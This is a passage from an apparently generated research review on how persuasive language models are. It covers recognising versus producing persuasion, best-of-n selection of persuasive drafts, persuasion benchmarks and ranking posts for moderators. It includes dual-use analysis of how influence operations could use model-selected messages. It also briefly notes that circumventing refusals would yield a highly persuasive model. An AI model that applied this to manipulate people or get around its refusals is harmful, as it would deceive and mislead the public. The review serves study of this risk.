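A loss of spread in a model's predictions should hurt accuracy more for persuasion than for most tasks, because people disagree so much about what is persuasive. If 60% of viewers like an image and 40% don't, a model that gives substantial probability to both reactions is closer to the truth than one that puts nearly all its probability on a rating of 7 out of 10. However, a model's uncertainty may not match the disagreement among viewers. Wang and colleagues' judges also rated the quality of chatbot replies, not whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

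The loss of spread can't explain much of what happened with images. Park and Kim, and Lee and colleagues, scored only the models' yes-or-no answers, which is like seeing only the most likely score. Reasoning did little harm to Wang and colleagues' judges when only their most likely score was used. But Phi and both Gemma models lost between six and eight points of balanced accuracy, so their verdicts must have become worse, not just more confident.

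A cleaner test would be easy to run on a model like GPT-5, which lets users set how much it reasons. Researchers could give it the same images and prompt at minimal and high effort, ask for a score from 0 to 10, and compare the AUC. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the images, so it would not change if reasoning raised or lowered the scores without changing their order.

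## From recognising persuasion to producing it and using it in influence operations

Rescala and colleagues tested whether models recognise convincing arguments because they were worried about misuse. They argue that if a model can tell what would convince a given person, someone could use it to target that person with misinformation, and that a recognition test would be an easy way to track this risk. But models have become very good at changing people's minds while remaining poor at predicting whose minds will change, so a low score on such a test gives little assurance that a model can't persuade people.

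### The argument step by step

The argument needs four premises:

1. A model can tell what a particular person would find convincing.
2. Whoever runs the model can use this ability to pick out existing content for that person, or to write several versions and keep the best.
3. Content chosen for one person persuades them noticeably more than content chosen for everybody.
4. The content reaches the right people.

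If all four premises hold, a model's ability to recognise persuasion makes tailored propaganda more dangerous. Rescala and colleagues also conclude that this ability can serve as a proxy for how well a model can microtarget political messages (adapt them to individuals). The four premises don't establish that, because it also requires that models that are bad at recognising persuasion are bad at persuading. Otherwise, a recognition test would classify dangerous models as safe.

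The evidence for the first premise is weak. GPT-4 correctly predicted which side a voter ended on in 44% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing, and GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of single ChangeMyView replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescala and colleagues suggest that models might do better with more information, such as a person's personality traits, or when several models pool their predictions. They also concede that narrowly defined audiences are harder and more expensive to reach, which bears on the fourth premise.

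The second premise has better support. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) compares a model that drafts many replies and picks the best one to a speaker with a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea in a 2025 study of UK adults, in which a chatbot sent whichever of 12 or 20 drafts had the highest predicted effect. The predictor was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations and each person's opinion before and after. With two sizes of Llama 3.1, choosing replies this way raised the average shift in opinion from 7.3 to about 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts are more alike, so choosing among them makes less difference.

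So a model that predicts persuasiveness can help produce more persuasive text, at least when it has learned from tens of thousands of real changes of opinion. An ordinary model asked to predict persuasiveness has not had this training. Fine-tuning Llama to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations worked less well, with no significant effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that actors with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems, because the small Llama, with its replies selected in this way, persuaded at least as well as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The warning is fair, but the small model relied on GPT-4o to score every draft, and GPT-4o had been trained to do so on data from a very large and expensive experiment.

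On the third premise, the same study measured how much personal information adds to persuasion. In some conversations, the chatbot knew the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. In others, it had also learned from data that included facts such as age and party, or the scoring model used those facts to choose the chatbot's replies. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

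The small gain from personalisation has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Hackenburg and colleagues take it as a sign that people respond to the same message in much the same way, which would leave little to gain from tailoring however good the models become. The models may instead be bad at using information about a person. In that case the first premise is the weak one, and a model that used this information better could gain more from tailoring.

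### Persuading people without predicting them

Models have persuaded people in randomised experiments for several years, and the newer ones do it better than most people can. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were, on average, about as persuasive as people. It pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025.

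The 12 results varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences in the model, the topic, and whether the persuader wrote one message or held a conversation. They warn that their analysis may fit noise. One result suggests that it does, because GPT-3 models appear more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors are held constant. Two of the 12 results measure only perceived persuasiveness.

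Later models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with advertisements in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people. When the issue was whether immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault blanked out the advertisement, so the comparison uses its effect in an earlier experiment. Adjusted for differences between the two samples, that effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

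This experiment compares two formats as well as two persuaders. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, far more than fits into a minute of video. Format can matter even when the persuader is the same. In the 2025 UK study, conversations shifted opinions further than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The comparison with video therefore doesn't show that the chatbots had better arguments, though a campaign deciding where to spend its money may not care about the reason.

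In a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 participants and no advertisement, each chatbot argued against the participant's own position. The estimated effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. In Park and Kim's test, GPT-5 called 44% of the unpersuasive images persuasive. Images and political conversations are very different, but the example shows that a model can be much better at persuading people than at recognising what is persuasive.

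*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. The study matched people in the UK with either a chatbot or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten policies. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The best performers could win £1,000.

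| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The effects in the middle column are relative to a non-political chat. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

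The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

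If this is right, a model can persuade someone without being able to predict what would persuade them. A human with 54 words has to guess which point will work, but when a model makes 37 claims, the listener only has to find a few of them convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several possible explanations. Another is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

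Chen, Kalla and Le's findings suggest that facts alone do not explain the models' persuasiveness. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, although the same instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts either. More text may help for reasons other than the facts in it. Neither study gives any sign that the models succeed by predicting which people will respond to which arguments.

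How well a model recognises persuasion is therefore a bad proxy for how well it persuades. The most direct check would be to rank the same models on how well they predict individuals' reactions and on how well they persuade people in an experiment, then compare the two rankings.

### How much a noisy predictor adds

A weak predictor can still be useful to someone with many drafts to choose from, whether that is a health campaign or a propagandist. Suppose they have *n* drafts and use the one with the highest predicted effect. On average, it beats a randomly chosen draft by

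gain = *r* × *s* × *E*(*n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the drafts' predicted and true effects, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how much the drafts differ. *E*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula works because the draft with the highest prediction is, on average, *E*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean prediction, and each standard deviation corresponds to an expected increase of *r* × *s* in true effect.

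With ten drafts, *E*(*n*) is 1.54. If *r* is 0.3 and *s* is one percentage point, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.46 percentage points. The table gives the gain in percentage points for other cases, with *s* still at one point.

| Drafts | *E*(*n*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
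| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

Writing more drafts soon stops being worthwhile. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, about as much as doubling the predictor's correlation would.

The formula assumes that predicted and true effects are jointly normal and that the drafts are independent. Drafts by one model for one purpose may be nearly identical, which reduces *s*. The formula also requires the correlation between predicted and true effects among these particular drafts. GPT-4's very high correlations across survey experiments can't be used here, because they come partly from telling easy topics from hard ones.

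An *r* of 0.3 is a reasonable guess. Under the same assumptions, a predictor with that correlation picks the better of two messages about 60% of the time. On pairs of ChangeMyView replies, GPT-5.4 mini was right 57% of the time, and GPT-5.5 would be right an estimated 62% or 63% of the time. But those figures are for one reader's response, while *r* is for the average across an audience. A model that had only learned to imitate people's ratings might do much worse. O'Keefe found an average correlation of −0.05 between ratings and actual effectiveness, and a predictor with an *r* of zero would not help, however many drafts it chose from.

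Few measurements of *s* exist. The nearest figure comes from the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which estimated a standard deviation of 0.7 points in the true effects of persuaders of the same type. With that value, the gain from ten drafts would fall to 0.32 points. But the figure measures variation between people holding whole conversations, and drafts of one message could vary more or less.

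The experiment with selected replies offers a rough check on *s*. Selecting from 12 drafts added 2.32 points for the Llama models over conversations of about seven turns. If each turn contributed equally, that is 0.33 points per turn, and dividing by *E*(12), which is 1.63, gives an *r* × *s* of 0.20. If *r* is 0.3, *s* is again about 0.7 points, but this agreement is probably luck, because replies build on each other and nobody reported this predictor's *r*. For commercial models choosing among 20 drafts, the gain was 0.80 points, which gives an *s* of only 0.2. These estimates suggest that one point is, if anything, a high value for *s*.

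For a yes-or-no outcome, a gain of 0.46 percentage points means 46 more people persuaded for every 10,000 reached. If an average draft persuades 100 of them, the selected one persuades 146, which is as many as the average draft would persuade if it were shown to 46% more people.

Other choices make a bigger difference. In the November 2025 experiment, the most and least persuasive chatbots were almost seven points apart. The 2025 UK study also selected only among replies that followed the same strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that selecting across strategies would give the predictor more variation.

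### When a model marks the test

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits providers of the most capable models to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. To avoid running a new human experiment for each model, many researchers have built automated tests in which other models serve as the audience or the judge.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In others, it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, defends a false claim, or plays a con artist asking for a donation. They then measured the correlation between the tests' rankings of the models.

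The average correlation between tests was 0.25 for the eight that gave stable results, and 0.24 with the ninth included. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Noise explains little of this disagreement, because most of the eight tests produced nearly the same ranking from each half of their items. The smallest models tended to rank as the least persuasive across tests. Among the five models accessed through their developers' services, the average correlation was 0.00. These five include the most capable models and are the ones regulators worry about most, though a ranking of only five models is crude.

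Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as a failure to persuade. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most refusals came from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, mainly on tasks that involved manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first or second on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but it refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a secret word.

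Some models refused without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the false claim it was asked to defend in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall score therefore greatly understates its ability to deceive. Anyone who got around these refusals would have one of the most persuasive models in the test.

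The tests also depend on recognising persuasion, so errors in recognising it become errors in measuring who can produce it. In two of them, a language model judges how persuasive the text is, and a third uses a smaller model that learned from people's judgements. Seven of the nine tests use GPT-4.1 mini as a simulated audience, which has to be persuaded by the things that would persuade a person. Models playing the poster on ChangeMyView did this only slightly better than chance. If a simulated audience is persuaded by any long, well-organised reply, the test may overstate how well the writers of such replies can persuade people.

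Dementaviciute and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against people on the only test with published human verdicts. Agreement was good, at 77% (Cohen's kappa 0.62), but the verdicts were about which of two written justifications was more persuasive, so they only check perceived persuasiveness. The rankings stayed fairly similar when a Claude model replaced the judge or the audience. This offers limited reassurance because two models can share a bias that people don't have, and on ChangeMyView the models agreed with one another more than with the posters.

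Some persuasion tests may mostly measure general ability. In the one where models argue for a subjective claim, the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and instruction-following. More capable models may well be more persuasive, but a developer who already has those ordinary scores learns little from the persuasion ranking.

### Ranking posts for moderators

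The same predictors could help a platform decide which posts to check first. Rescala and colleagues say only in general terms that their work could inform safeguards, but the selection problem is similar enough to estimate the benefit.

Suppose a predictor with an *r* of 0.3 ranks posts by how far each would shift opinion, and moderators can review only the top tenth. Under the same normal assumption, they would see about 22% of the most persuasive tenth, compared with 10% if they chose posts at random. Almost four in five of the most persuasive posts would still go unreviewed.

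However, moderators have an advantage over campaigns because their queue covers many issues at once. Even a predictor that only identifies the topics on which people are easily persuaded can help them set priorities. If the correlation across a mixed queue reached the 0.85 that Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on survey experiments, moderators would see about 62% of the most persuasive tenth of posts. This estimate is probably too high, because real posts are messier than survey messages.

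Platforms also know how many people have seen each post, which can matter more than how persuasive the post is predicted to be. A post with a million views that shifts opinion by half a percentage point changes about 5,000 minds, while a post with 10,000 views that shifts it by two points changes about 200.

Persuasive posts aren't necessarily harmful. A good predictor would flag an effective vaccination campaign as readily as an effective campaign against vaccines, so moderators would still have to check whether the content is true. They can't rely on readers to do this. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

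### Reach and credibility

Experiments recruit participants and pay them for their attention. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few strangers will talk to a propagandist for that long. An influence operation has to find an audience and then seem credible enough for people to keep reading.

Suppose an operation posts social media comments under invented names and also gets an article into an established news outlet. The article reaches the outlet's readers and benefits from some of its credibility, while the comments can persuade only through their wording. If 200 people read the comments and an average draft persuades one reader in 100, the comments persuade two people. Using the noisy predictor above to choose among ten drafts adds about one more. At the same one-in-100 rate, an average article with 50,000 readers persuades 500 people, and probably more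 if readers trust the outlet.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the 2026 study gives reasons to think that reach often matters more than wording. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, and that platforms' identity checks may keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience. The effects of a single conversation also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Lasting change would probably require reaching the same people repeatedly.

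Chatbots could remove some of these obstacles. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The chatbots that people choose to consult may be a greater danger. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about malicious actors gaining control of AI systems that voters treat as an authority on elections, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. Whoever controlled such a system would already have an audience that trusts it, and even the half a point that a noisy predictor adds could apply to millions of conversations.
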